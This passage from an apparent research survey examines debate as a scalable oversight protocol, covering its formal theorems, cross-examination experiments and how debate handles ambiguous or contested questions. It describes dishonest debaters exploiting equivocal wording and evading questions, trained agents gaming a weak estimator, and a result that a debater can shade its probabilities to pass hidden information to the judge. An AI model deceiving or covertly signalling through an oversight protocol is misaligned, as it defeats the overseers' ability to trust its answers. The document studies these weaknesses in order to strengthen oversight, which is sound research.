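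Gordon and colleagues don't claim to avoid this problem. They argue that every classifier already favours some people's voices, and that it is better to decide openly whose voices to favour. They also say that the method is progress "in the hands of a well-intentioned actor". That condition is hard for an oversight protocol to meet, because a company that uses a panel to decide whether its own model behaves acceptably has an interest in the verdict and could easily influence it by choosing the jurors. The company should at least publish the panel's composition before it sees the verdicts.

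Jury learning can also search for the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its decision, which may be more useful for oversight than the verdicts themselves. If replacing one juror in twelve with someone from another group would reverse the decision, the verdict depends more on the makeup of the panel than on the comment being judged. A protocol that put debates before a panel could run the same search and report the smallest change that would reverse the result. But the simulated jurors in the original system don't deliberate or hear arguments, so developers would first need data on how different people respond to the same debate.

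## What the theory of debate assumes about human judgment

Several theorems show that an honest debater can win under certain conditions. They model human judgment as a "human oracle" that answers any question it receives. The oracle's answer to a given question is fixed in some theorems and varies at random in others, but all of them assume that the question under debate has a clear yes-or-no answer.

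### A long computation that consults people

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The researcher plans to collect the published studies, drop any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that run for at least six weeks and measure final exam results, and statistically combine the results of the rest. Much of this is mechanical, but deciding whether a study has a clear flaw takes judgment. Asking people to judge every study might cost too much.

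The formal model has four parts.

- The computation is the researcher's plan. It takes a question, runs for a limited number of steps and ends with yes or no.
- The human oracle answers the questions of judgment that come up along the way.
- The two provers, Alice and Bob, are AI systems that can carry out the plan and predict how people would answer. They are the debaters.
- The verifier reads a little of the debate, puts a few questions to the oracle and announces the result.

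In the simplest protocol, Alice writes out every step of the computation, Bob points to a step that he says is wrong, and the verifier checks only that step. If Alice's final answer is wrong, at least one of her steps must be wrong, so an honest Bob always has one to point to. The number of human answers needed stays the same however long the computation is. People give these answers only during training. Afterwards, a user trusts Alice's answer unless Bob objects.

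The theory needs a second prover because human judgment is a black box, meaning that nobody can inspect its inner workings. A single untrusted prover can convince a weak verifier when the task is mathematically precise, but the best-known theorems showing this fail when the computation consults a black box. Competition between two provers overcomes this limitation.

In this model, the correct answer is whatever the plan would produce if someone carried it out in full. This is a sensible standard for overseeing long tasks. It also means that every question has a correct answer as long as the oracle's replies are fixed. Suppose the plan for "Are viruses alive?" is to ask a particular biologist, who says no. Choosing that plan and that biologist made the question determinate before the debate began. The correct answer is no by definition, and a debate that returns it has worked perfectly.

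### The gap between yes and no

People don't all give the same answer, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also consider an oracle that answers each question yes with some probability. The plan's output then varies too, so they redefine the correct answer as yes if the plan outputs yes with probability above 2/3, and no if that probability is below 1/3.

The definition doesn't cover a question for which the plan returns yes 52 per cent of the time. Strictly, a plan that leaves even one question in the gap doesn't meet the definition, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. On a more generous reading, the guarantee holds only for the clear questions.

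Computer scientists routinely use these thresholds for randomized algorithms. The designer of such an algorithm can often ensure that no input falls in the gap between them, since the randomness is part of the design. Here some of the randomness comes from differences between people, which no designer can remove. Suppose the caffeine analysis shows a benefit with one large study included and no effect without it. If 48 per cent of raters think the study has a clear flaw, the plan returns yes 52 per cent of the time.

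A debate on this question would still return an answer. For clear questions, the theorem guarantees that a single debate returns yes at least 3/5 of the time if the answer is yes, and at most 2/5 of the time if it is no. The standard way to make the result more reliable is to repeat the debate and take the majority outcome. The table shows how often the majority outcome is yes, assuming independent runs.

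| Chance of yes in one run | Majority of 101 runs | Majority of 1,001 runs | Majority of 10,001 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 98% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 52% | 66% | 90% | over 99.99% |
| 48% | 34% | 10% | under 0.01% |

In the first row, about a hundred runs are enough. In the other two rows, repetition turns a difference of four percentage points in how people answer into opposite verdicts, each nearly certain. Repeating the debate removes the effect of which raters happened to answer, but the raters still disagree.

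A protocol could avoid this by reporting the tally of yes and no results, which requires no extra runs. After 1,001 runs, the share of yes results will usually be within about three points of 52 per cent, which is close enough to show that the question lies in the gap. But the tally wouldn't show whether the raters were firmly divided or each undecided.

### Predicting how raters will split

The protocol for a varying oracle is more tolerant of disagreement than the thresholds suggest.

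1. Alice claims that the plan outputs yes with a probability of at least 2/3, and Bob disputes this.
2. They go through the plan step by step. At each step, Alice states the probability that the result is yes.
3. Alice and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two and drop any whole part, so neither can control the total. If it is no higher than Alice's probability, the step comes out as yes.
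4. Bob can stop the debate if he thinks one of Alice's probabilities is wrong. The verifier then puts that one question to many raters. Alice wins if the share who say yes is close to her figure, and otherwise Bob wins.
5. If Bob never stops the debate, the result of the last step is the verdict.

In the caffeine example, Alice might say there is a 3/4 chance that a person would find a clear flaw in a particular study. If Bob objects and about three-quarters of the raters see a flaw, Alice wins. Nobody treats the remaining quarter as mistaken, because her job was to predict their judgments too. Disagreement about a single step is therefore a problem for this protocol only if it leaves the final answer in the gap.

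Alice's probabilities needn't be exact, so small errors could add up over a long computation. To limit this, the theorem requires the plan to be *K*-Lipschitz. If *O* and *O*′ are two oracles, then

|P(yes with *O*) − P(yes with *O*′)| < *K* × *D*

where P is the probability that the plan outputs yes, and *D* is the largest difference between the two oracles' probabilities on any single question.

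Suppose a plan consists of 20 questions, and its output is yes only if every reply is yes. If each reply is yes 99 per cent of the time, the output is yes 82 per cent of the time. At 98 per cent per question, this falls to 67 per cent. A one-point change in each reply therefore shifts the output by 15 points, so *K* must be at least 15. At 94 per cent per question, the output is yes only 29 per cent of the time, so a five-point change in each reply turns a clear yes into a clear no. If the plan instead used the answer to one of the 20 questions, picked at random, its output would shift by no more than the replies do.

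The number of human answers the verifier needs grows with *K*², so debate saves work only if *K* is well below the square root of the number of steps. The published constants are also so large that checking one disputed step would take millions of answers even if *K* were 1. These constants are there to make the proof work, and a practical version would have to use far fewer answers.

For open questions, the two oracles can represent two panels of raters, such as the experts and crowdworkers whose labels Jha compared. A small *K* means that replacing one panel with another can't change the plan's output much, but even a small change can reverse the answer. If the output starts at 52 per cent, a new panel that shifts it by five points can take it to 47, and enough repetition will then produce a confident no.

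### Giving probabilities to subclaims

Doubly-efficient debate requires Alice to write out her whole argument, which may be extremely long. Recursive protocols avoid this. Alice splits her claim into parts, Bob picks the part he thinks is false, and they repeat this until a person can check what is left. But Bob may know there is a flaw without being able to find it, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime, and supports this by dividing the possible factors into a thousand ranges and saying that no range contains a factor. Bob can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime, but finding a factor may be too hard for either debater. He then has to guess which range to challenge.

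*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives Bob an easier job. Alice, now the prover, still breaks the question into subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, only has to say how probable they are. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low. She breaks that subclaim down in turn, and Bob gives probabilities for the new parts. Alice gains if these imply that his earlier estimate was too high or too low, as she claimed. At the last level, the human oracle answers a small question, and the difference between its answer and Bob's estimate determines the reward.

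In the prime-number example, Bob can say that the smallest factor is equally likely to be in any of the thousand ranges. He can then give each of Alice's subclaims a probability of 99.9 per cent while remaining certain that her conclusion is false. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she can't reliably show that any of his probabilities is wrong.

However, Bob could use the same tactic against a correct argument. The theorem therefore guarantees success for an honest Alice only if her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of having the wrong answer, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, even if the errors are coordinated in the most damaging way. An earlier version of the paper used conditional probabilities in this definition, which invalidated the main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects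 this by using the overall (marginal) probability of an error in each subclaim.

Suppose 60 of 90 studies find that a drug works, and we accept the claim if a majority do. Overturning the claim requires discrediting at least 15 of the 60. If exactly 15 are wrong, chosen at random, each supporting study has a 1 in 4 chance of being wrong, but the claim is certain to lose its majority. The conclusion's chance of being wrong is four times that of any supporting study, so ρ is 4. In a chain of 20 steps that must all be true, one wrong step is enough to overturn the conclusion. If exactly one step is wrong and it is equally likely to be any of them, each step has a 1 in 20 chance of being wrong and the conclusion is certainly wrong, so ρ is 20.

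Now suppose all 20 steps are correct. Bob can still say that exactly one is wrong and that he doesn't know which. He then gives each step a 95% chance of being correct, which is only five points too low, so Alice gains little by proving any one of them. Yet he has made her conclusion look certainly false. He would give the same figures if there really were a hidden flaw, so the protocol can't distinguish the two cases and rejects both arguments.

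The oracle in this protocol always gives the same yes or no to the same question, so Bob has no way to say that a small question is open. If he gives 50 per cent because a case is borderline, and Alice correctly predicts that the oracle will say yes, he loses half a point. He does better by learning how the oracle tends to answer borderline questions. In the 2023 protocol, by contrast, predicting an even split among raters would have been the right choice.

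### False, or not shown?

A rejected argument should count as "not shown". Alice's expected reward can be low because her answer is wrong, because every argument she can find is unstable, or because the subclaims are too hard for the debaters. For example, a correct mathematical proof may depend on every one of its steps, so this protocol could reject it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest sending mathematical subclaims to a proof-checking program and using debate for the fuzzier ones.

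If the protocol rejects Alice's argument for yes, it hasn't established that the answer is no. A designer could have her defend each answer in a separate debate and, if she loses both, report that neither answer has been shown. This would take many runs, because the theorem is about average rewards over many questions and the reward from a single debate is unreliable evidence.

The newer protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) makes it easier to see why a debater loses. Alice states an answer to each subclaim. Bob first calculates whether her argument is too sensitive to errors in those answers, and if it is, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, favoring those that matter more, and the debate continues from there. If Alice says that 50 of 99 papers support her, she loses for sensitivity, because one bad paper would overturn the majority.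 If she says that 60 of 90 do when there is actually no majority, at least 15 of the 60 don't support her, so Bob has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking one of them. With three levels of such claims, he has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching her, although the full argument could have 729,000 endpoints.

Rejecting the argument from 50 of 99 papers seems right for a closely balanced question. Repeated voting would have turned that narrow margin into a firm yes. Alice can lose because her argument was too sensitive or because the judge contradicted her. Both losses count the same for her reward, but only the judge's contradiction is evidence against what she said, so a protocol for open questions should record why she lost.

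However, stability doesn't guarantee that a question has a single answer. All 60 papers might support the claim that caffeine improves "learning" if the word means exam results, but none might if it means long-term memory. The argument is stable under either meaning, and the debate would never reveal that the answer depends on which one the asker meant.

Li and colleagues also assume that everyone agrees beforehand on how the answers to the subclaims determine the answer to the main question, for example by majority vote. For many contested questions, such as whether Joe was responsible for his son's injury, this is what people disagree about.

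The protocol also relies heavily on fixed answers. Bob needs about 190 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of catching a lie in the three-level example, and a single loss is enough to judge Alice dishonest. This rule is safe if an honest Alice never loses. But if each run ends with a question to one rater, and one rater in twenty gives the unexpected answer, an honest Alice would almost certainly lose at least once in 190 runs. The designers could prevent this by letting a panel vote on each small question, but they would then be using the majority's answer as another gold label.

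According to a lower bound in the same paper, no protocol can do much better while it treats human judgment as a black box. For more sensitive arguments, the verifier needs more human answers. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could "read the code" of human judgment, but they leave open other ways of relaxing the assumption. An oracle allowed to reply "it depends what you mean" could at least report that a question is underspecified, though it might not reduce the number of human answers that debate needs.

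### An attempt to train the debaters

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models as the prover and the estimator on the QuALITY story questions. Two larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, stood in for the human oracle and checked the final subclaims by majority vote. The training was meant to match the estimator's probabilities to the oracle's answers, and it rewarded the prover for exposing the estimator's mistakes.

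The paper's summary reports that the agents fell into degenerate strategies, which either exploited weaknesses in the estimator or conveyed no information. The detailed results look more like a failure to learn anything. The prover barely changed from its starting point, and its average reward stayed negative or near zero. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims were mostly unrelated to one another, and the estimator rated each of them near 50 per cent even though it could read the story.

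The main experiments used a model with only 1 billion parameters for about 100 rounds of training, and versions with 3 and 8 billion did little better. Guan and Hou say the results don't refute the protocol. They blame a mismatch between its incentives and what training can teach, but with models this small it's hard to separate that from a lack of ability. The experiment is weak evidence about the theory. It provides no evidence about open questions because every story question had a known answer, but it does include a 50 per cent estimate that reflected only the estimator's ignorance.

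### Counting disagreement as error

People can also make the same mistake every time, and asking more people won't correct it. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 proposal from the UK government's AI Security Institute, represents human answers to each question as a probability distribution. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, though nobody knows which ones.

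To allow for these errors, the protocol lets Bob choose a rule that picks out up to a fraction ε of the questions. He can replace the oracle's answer to any question the rule picks out. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that survives any replacements Bob could make.

The fraction of questions people get wrong depends on which questions are counted. If people are wrong on 1 per cent of a million ordinary questions, they are wrong on 10,000, and skilled debaters might steer every debate towards those. A low error rate on ordinary questions therefore gives little assurance that people will judge debates correctly. Developers can observe which questions come up in debates, but they still have to assume how often people get those wrong.

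A reader of the proposal asked how anyone could measure ε without knowing the correct answers. One reply was that larger teams with more expertise and time could provide a partial check. Another was to raise ε until the system stops making useful progress and then lower it a little. The second method measures how much error the system can guard against while still making useful progress, which may be largely unrelated to the actual amount of error.

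A protocol can't literally treat a contested answer as one of these errors, because an error is a departure from the correct answer. If 60 per cent of people would let one patient be paralysed to save four and 40 per cent wouldn't, we can't count either group as wrong without taking a side. Counting the minority as wrong would return to the old theory that disagreement is noise.

But we could let Bob replace contested answers without assuming that anyone is wrong, simply because the argument shouldn't depend on them. Alice would then win only if her conclusion held whichever side of each dispute one took. This is much like Fine's view that a vague sentence is true only if it is true on every way of making it precise. Using the proposal this way seems better than taking it literally, and it would protect people in the minority from conclusions that rest on the majority's values.

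The difficulty is that disagreement is common. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found signs of two interpretations in a fifth of their sentence pairs. If Bob could change a fifth of the answers about our 90 drug studies, he could overturn 18, and the majority survives the loss of only 14. Contested answers also cluster. Any argument about the paralysed patient will probably have to say whether it is acceptable to harm one person to help others. Bob needs to change only that answer, and he can do so whether Alice argues for yes or no, so she would lose both debates. That is the right outcome if the protocol reports that neither answer has been shown.

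Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, make a similar assumption, which lets them remove the second debater. They object that debate needs two equally capable models, one of them truthful, which may be unrealistic. Their main protocols assume that the computation's output stays the same when a small fraction of the oracle's answers change, so the verifier can spot-check the answers a single prover reports. If more than 1 per cent of those answers are false, 300 random checks will find a false one about 95 per cent of the time.

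Chen and colleagues consider this assumption natural because human judgment is prone to error. If a task doesn't meet it, they suggest rephrasing the question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. These remedies help with careless mistakes, but rephrasing an underspecified question may lead people to a different reading, and taking the majority answer to a contested one hides the dispute. If spot checks use single raters, an honest prover who reports the majority answer to a question that splits people 60–40 will seem to be lying whenever the check reaches someone in the minority.

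### A fixed distance from the truth

Some theoretical work leaves out people's opinions. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) study how much of a debate the judge has to read when the correct answer is a fixed function of the input that everyone knows how to define. For an input of a million bits, about 20 well-chosen bits can be enough. The paper lists questions about human values as an open problem.

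Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, assign every possible answer a distance from the truth. They do this even for "Which restaurant should I go to?", where the distance could be how dissatisfied the asker would be. This allows for more than one correct answer, since two equally good restaurants can both have a distance of zero, in which case it doesn't matter which one wins. For a group of friends with different tastes, though, someone first has to combine their dissatisfaction into one number, and the friends may not agree on how.

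Answers can also be numbers between 0 and 1, for questions about how far something is true. The right answer to whether viruses are alive could then be exactly 0.5. But a failed debate can also produce 0.5. Suppose a question asks whether an odd number of ten statements are true, the judge thinks each is as likely to be true as false, and each debater can reveal at most nine. The judge will consider odd and even equally likely until all ten are revealed, and either debater can prevent that by revealing none. The best answer for both debaters is therefore 0.5, although the correct answer is 0 or 1.

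In this model, debaters can only reveal true facts, so nobody has to refute a lie. Truth-telling wins if each debater has enough turns to reveal every fact that matters. With one turn too few, the result can be as wrong as possible. One side may need to establish ten facts while the other only has to keep quiet about them. A debater can also waste time by raising unlikely problems that take several turns to answer. Debate works better when the facts are independent pieces of evidence, like the pros and cons of a car. Each side then presents its strongest points, and the order in which they speak doesn't matter.

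Kovařík and Carey propose testing a debate by swapping who speaks first. If the result changes a great deal, the debate probably isn't tracking the truth. Suppose that when both debaters play their best, the judge settles on 0.3 in one order and 0.7 in the other. Any answer between those figures is then a good one for the debaters to give, and wherever the truth lies, some of those answers are at least 0.2 away from it. The test doesn't require a known correct answer, so developers could use it on open questions. It would miss a judge with a consistent bias, who gives the same verdict in either order.

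## Ambiguous wording inside a debate

The theorems about debate assume that the debaters and the judge understand each claim in the same way. In the debates OpenAI ran in late 2019, people often didn't, and dishonest debaters learned to exploit this. Barnes and colleagues took their questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of puzzles that require a good grasp of concepts but little mathematics. One puzzle asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. One debater argued honestly for the right answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

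### Calling a question unclear

At first the debaters took turns writing free-form statements of up to 350 characters. These debates didn't work reliably, even when clever and motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater could ignore a question, pretend to misunderstand it, or object that it was too poorly specified to answer. In one debate, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same after an iceberg melted, even if the ice's density varied from place to place. The dishonest debater asked what "the density varying" meant and whether the overall density stayed constant, then added a new question to change the subject.

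An honest but confused debater might have written the same reply. A judge can test an objection like this by asking whether the answer depends on the point it raises. Floating ice displaces its own weight of water, so the level stays the same whatever the overall density is, and the objection was irrelevant. The number of primes between 0 and 5, though, depends on whether 5 counts, so a debater could fairly object that the question is unclear.

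To stop the evasion, the team structured the debates. Each debater made a few claims and objected to the other's. One disputed objection became the topic of the next round, and the last round decided the debate. Each argument had to fit into 250 characters, which made it hard to be precise, and a claim taken out of context can often mean several things.

The judge in a debate may not notice ambiguous wording. *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* argues that someone with a shallow understanding of a text often can't tell that it is ambiguous. The essay is about a related method that splits a task among helpers who each see a small part. A commenter concedes that a small core of reasoning couldn't detect ambiguity reliably, but hopes that many helpers together could learn to. A debate judge has to rely on the debaters to point out the ambiguity.

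### Counting 5 twice

The dishonest debaters argued for a conclusion Y by claiming X and saying that X implies Y. On one meaning, X was true but didn't imply Y, and on another it implied Y but was false. The debaters adopted the first meaning when the opponent disputed X, and the second when the opponent disputed the step from X to Y.

In one debate, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, "its displacement increases, so the water spills over". If "its" refers only to the ice, the displacement does increase, but this doesn't show that the total displacement does. If "its" refers to the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill, but that displacement doesn't increase.

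The false claim that there are five primes between 0 and 10 works the same way. It relies on three steps: there are three primes between 0 and 5, there are two between 5 and 10, and we can add these numbers to get the total. The table shows what happens on each reading of "between".

| End points that count | Primes between 0 and 5 | Primes between 5 and 10 | Sum | What is wrong with the argument |
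|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2, 3, 5 | 5, 7 | 5 | It counts 5 twice |
| Upper only | 2, 3, 5 | 7 | 4 | The second range has one prime, not two |
| Lower only | 2, 3 | 5, 7 | 4 | The first range has two primes, not three |
| Neither | 2, 3 | 7 | 3 | Both counts are wrong, and the sum leaves out 5 |

Each of the three steps is true on two of the four readings, but no reading makes all three true. If the debate narrows to whether there are two primes between 5 and 10, the dishonest debater can list 5 and 7 and win. The honest debater would have to explain how this conflicts with a step from an earlier round, which is difficult to do in 250 characters and hard for a judge to follow. The judge can't rule against everyone who speaks ambiguously, because honest debaters do it too.

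### Questioning an earlier copy

The team's remedy was cross-examination, which lets a debater question an earlier version of the opponent.

1. The debater picks a statement that the opponent made earlier and writes a question about it, in up to 200 characters.
2. A copy of the opponent, as it was just after making the statement, answers in up to 200 characters. The copy doesn't know how the debate continued, so it can't choose the meaning that would now be most convenient.
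3. The debater uses the answer to decide which part of the argument to attack.
4. If the opponent later relies on a different meaning, the debater can quote the earlier answer to the judge.

In the team's example, the dishonest debater claims there are nine primes up to 20 (there are eight), and the debate narrows to whether five of them are no greater than 10. The honest debater asks a copy to define "between 5 and 10" using the symbols <, > and =. The copy says it means more than 5 and at most 10, as in the second row of the table. The two ranges now meet without overlapping, but the upper one contains only the prime 7, so the honest debater disputes the claim that it contains two. The judge only has to check a few numbers. If the copy had said that both end points count, the honest debater would have disputed the addition instead.

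Cross-examination is easy to arrange for language models because, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out, one can query the same model again with the earlier messages of the debate removed from its context. In the human debates that Michael and colleagues ran later, the judge could question the debaters mid-debate. Questioning debaters mid-debate is simpler, but they know everything said so far and can adjust their answers to suit.

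*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's plans, still includes cross-examination as a way to make debaters commit to a position. There is little direct evidence that this works. Barnes and her co-authors report that cross-examination seemed to help in several examples, but they give no figures for how much it improved judges' accuracy. The theoretical case is stronger, because cross-examination extends the range of problems that idealised debates can solve.

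### When both readings are fair

Cross-examination exposes an argument that works only if a word changes its meaning halfway through. But suppose the question is how many primes there are between 0 and 5, and Alice says three while Bob says two. When questioned, Alice's copies always say that 5 counts, and Bob's always say that it doesn't. Each debater has a sound argument on a reasonable reading, so neither can expose an inconsistency in the other's.

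The same thing can happen with "Are viruses alive?" Alice may consistently use "alive" to mean carrying genes and evolving, while Bob uses it to mean reproducing without a host cell. Cross-examination helps because the judge learns that the debaters agree about viruses and disagree only about what "alive" means. But it doesn't give the judge a reason to prefer either definition. The team's instruction to assume that only one debater is honest could also lead the judge to look for a lie when both are honest.

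Honest answers can look evasive too. If Alice asks a copy of Bob whether viruses are alive, it might reply that neither yes nor no is really correct. Barnes and colleagues say that a debater who gives such a reply shouldn't be able to use the claim later to support an argument, which seems fair. But they also hope that, if a debater rejects all the options, the opponent can rephrase the question and then quote the replies as proof of unhelpful behaviour. On a borderline question, a judge who accepted that proof would penalise the most accurate answer in the debate. In Google DeepMind's version, the opponent is asked to commit to true or false, which leaves even less room for such an answer.

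Debaters who answer consistently can still choose how to present a question. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies the 2023 protocol in which Alice states a probability for each step and Bob can dispute it. Holland, Zhu and Xue prove that Alice can shift her probabilities by amounts too small for a dispute to succeed, and so pass the judge information about something unrelated to the question. The total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds while Alice still wins as often as she needs to. As a partial remedy, they propose checking for small discrepancies that persist over several rounds.

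Their result concerns hidden information, not ambiguous words, but it suggests a limit to consistency checks. Alice's shaded probabilities differ from the true ones, but a debater who always argues from the more favourable of a question's two fair readings isn't departing from a single correct reading, so there is no discrepancy to find.

### Honest copies that disagree

Nobody can copy a human debater, so the team devised a substitute to use in experiments with people, but had not tested it. Alice and Bob each have a partner who leaves the room. If Alice suspects that Bob has changed what he meant by a claim, she can challenge him with a question, which Bob and his partner both answer. Bob's partner reads the debate only up to that claim, along with any notes Bob made about his meaning. Alice's partner then reads the whole debate and guesses which answer came from Bob's partner. If the guess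 is right, Alice's team wins.

Commenters on the writeup by Barnes and colleagues found several problems with this procedure. A blind guess is right half the time, so a team that expects to lose should always challenge. The team that challenges also gets to share more of the debate with its absent member than the other team does. A team could call for cross-examination just to bring that member up to date.

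One reader proposed a simpler rule. Alice asks a yes-or-no question, Bob and his partner both answer it, and Alice wins outright if their answers differ. Her own partner does not take part, which removes the chance of a lucky guess and leaks less information. The reader noted that Alice could still win by asking something so abstruse that two honest people would probably answer differently, such as whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it.

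Another reader objected that Bob and his partner could agree to say yes to everything, and suggested reversing the question for one of them at random. The first reader replied that Alice could word her question so that a yes helps her argument. The second reader also defended the human guesser, who can recognize "dog" and "canine" as the same answer, though a mechanical comparison of the words would count them as different.

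The objection about obscure questions matters most for open questions. Honest partners could easily give different answers to "Are viruses alive?", so Alice would have good reason to ask it in a debate about viruses. If each partner independently says yes 60 per cent of the time, their answers will differ 48 per cent of the time, so Alice will win nearly half her challenges against an honest team.

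AI debaters face a similar risk. The team's rules let a debater ask the same question about ten times and choose which answer to show the judge. If copies of an honest model say yes to a borderline question 90 per cent of the time, ten attempts have a 65 per cent chance of producing both a yes and a no. A dishonest opponent could present the two answers as a contradiction.

A fairer protocol would show the judge every answer and when in the debate each copy was made. If nearly all the early copies give one meaning and nearly all the later ones give another, the debater has probably changed position to suit the argument. If copies from the same moment disagree, the claim may be borderline, or the debater may not know.

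### What the asker meant

Cross-examination fixes what the debaters mean, but the question itself may still be unclear. In the comments, one of the researchers suggests defining a question by what its asker would have said about its meaning when they wrote it. In the odd example under discussion, someone asks whether to have whatever dinner the debater thinks best. The asker couldn't say whether this means the same as "Should I eat potatoes tonight?", but they could say that it does if the debater recommends potatoes.

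The researcher was fairly happy with this definition for questions debaters write during a debate, since a copy of the debater can answer for them. The researcher was less sure about using it for the original question, and didn't know whether that question's meaning should be allowed to depend on things the asker doesn't know.

In later debates, the team had a person called the question-definer answer questions about a puzzle's wording without seeing the debate. The question-definer could read other puzzles from the same book to learn which assumptions were usual, but couldn't see the answer to the one being debated. This made it hard for the question-definer to favour a side, because they didn't know which side a definition would help.

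This works well for the question about primes between 0 and 5, because the asker can say whether 5 counts. For viruses, it depends on what the asker meant. A student who meant "Can viruses reproduce on their own?" can say so, and the answer is no. A student who meant "alive" in its ordinary sense has nothing more to clarify, and the question still has no answer. If the question-definer then picks a boundary, it replaces the student's meaning with a new one.

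Choices between actions raise a different problem, because the asker may not yet have the preference that would settle the question. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Abram Demski, imagines someone who finds a $100 bill and asks what they should do with it. One AI system recommends buying a kitten, and another recommends bringing doughnuts to work every day until the money runs out. The asker could explain whether "should" means what would make them happiest or what would do the most good. But if they have never considered whether they would prefer a pet or popularity with their colleagues, no record of what they meant contains the answer. Asking them might lead them to form a preference, but that would be a new decision, and how the options are described could influence it.

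### Better instead of true

Another fix is to have the judge decide which answer is better, without asking whether either is true. The original proposal by Irving and colleagues was similar, in that it had the judge reward the debater who gave the most "true, useful information" about a question or a proposed action. In the 2019 rules, the judge decides whether a claim plus an objection is more accurate and helpful than the claim alone.

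The team later made comparing answers an explicit principle, because even a simple sentence can have an unclear truth value. Since France has no king, philosophers disagree about whether "The King of France is bald" is false or neither true nor false. A judge who only compares answers doesn't need to settle this, because "France has no king" is clearly a better reply than "yes" or "no".

The same approach works for viruses if the debaters can choose their answers. "They carry genes and evolve but can't reproduce without a host cell, so it depends on what you mean by alive" is better than a bare yes or no. But if one debater has to argue for yes and the other for no, the judge has to compare two poor answers, and choosing between them might be as hard as deciding whether viruses are alive.

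For the $100 bill, asking which answer is better is more natural, because an action isn't true or false. Part of the comparison is factual, and a debater can help the judge with that part, for example by pointing out that the asker might have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets. Once the facts are clear, the judge still has to weigh a kitten against doughnuts, and which is better depends on whose standards are used. The judge's may not be the asker's. It would help to combine the two repairs and tell the judge to use the asker's priorities, as far as anyone knows them.

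A reader of the writeup by Barnes and colleagues doubted that any such repair would be enough for questions about values. The reader gave the example of whether viruses are alive, a dispute that lasts because the question relies on a vague definition. People made progress by understanding the complications and no longer insisting on a category. But someone who asks whether it is right to take action A or action B still has to take one of them after dropping the word "right", and the choice may have no right answer or more than one.

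The $100 question may have more than one right answer. If the asker would be equally happy with either purchase, a debate can harmlessly pick one, as long as the verdict doesn't imply that the other was a mistake. The question of whether to paralyse one patient to save four others may have no right answer, because some people think that operating wrongs the one and refusing wrongs the four. On that view, the objection to the winning answer is still valid after the debate, even if the verdict calls that answer "better" instead of "right".

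### Scoring claims that nobody can refute

Demski has also questioned whether an honest judge would give debaters the right incentives. A judge who backs whichever answer looks more likely to be true would often fail to reward a debater for exposing an opponent's lie. Exposing the lie doesn't prove the debater's own answer, especially early in training, when both debaters may be lying. If the judge instead accepts every claim that nobody has refuted, whoever speaks last has the advantage.

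Demski then considers a rule under which the first debater to make a claim that the judge can recognise as false loses. If neither does, the judge backs the more likely answer. This gives debaters a reason to say very little. In an invented debate about the sum of a long list of numbers, one AI system says 92. The other says 91 and supports it by claiming that the two halves of the list add up to 50 and 41. The system that answered 92 refuses to give a breakdown, since this would only provide more claims to attack.

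On vague questions, the rule doesn't protect debaters from the judge's leanings. The judge can't recognise either "viruses are alive" or "viruses are not alive" as false, so neither debater loses for making their claim. The judge then picks whichever answer they were already inclined to accept.

Christiano replied that a debater who justifies a claim should beat one who doesn't, and that judges should more or less ignore a claim if the opposite could be defended equally well in the time available. This is sensible for a vague claim made during a debate, because neither side can then build on it. But if the vague claim is the main question, ignoring it leaves the judge with nothing to decide. Christiano also said that how much a judge should infer from an unchallenged claim is an open research question.

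*Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, a later proposal by Demski, has the judge assess each reply on its merits, without assuming that either debater is honest. A debater gains 1 point for a reply that seems to defeat the previous argument, and the opponent loses 2. Conceding scores 0. In the example, the second AI system objects that the asker may have to move somewhere that doesn't allow pets, so the second system has +1 and the first has −2. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten, and that the asker's health-conscious colleagues would barely touch the doughnuts. The second then concedes, so both finish on −1 and the kitten remains the answer.

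Letting debaters concede is useful because they can stop when they have nothing to dispute. But the proposal assumes that every bad argument has a reply that exposes its flaw, so an honest debater can expect to survive a dishonest attack. On an open question, a good argument may also have a good reply, which has a good reply in turn. If the judge finds each one decisive, both debaters lose a point with every further pair of replies. The second debater does best to concede at once, so the first answer stands because it came first.

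Honest debaters would also concede immediately to a correct answer, so the judge couldn't tell the two cases apart. Demski withdrew much of the argument for this scoring after a discussion with a reader. If a dishonest debater can always find another convincing reply, no judge can distinguish an honest debate from a dishonest one. On a question like whether viruses are alive, two honest debaters might keep finding convincing replies for just as long.

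## Whether adversarial formats make open questions look settled

Two honest debaters might keep finding convincing replies about whether viruses are alive indefinitely, but a debate has a fixed length, and the judge usually names a winner at the end. Someone who sees only the verdict can't tell from it whether the question has a determinate answer, as the number of primes between 0 and 10 does. Since 2024, several teams have run debates on questions without agreed answers and found that model judges often pick a side on questions where the same models stay neutral if asked directly. It is less clear how much of this the debate causes.

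### Measuring false determinacy

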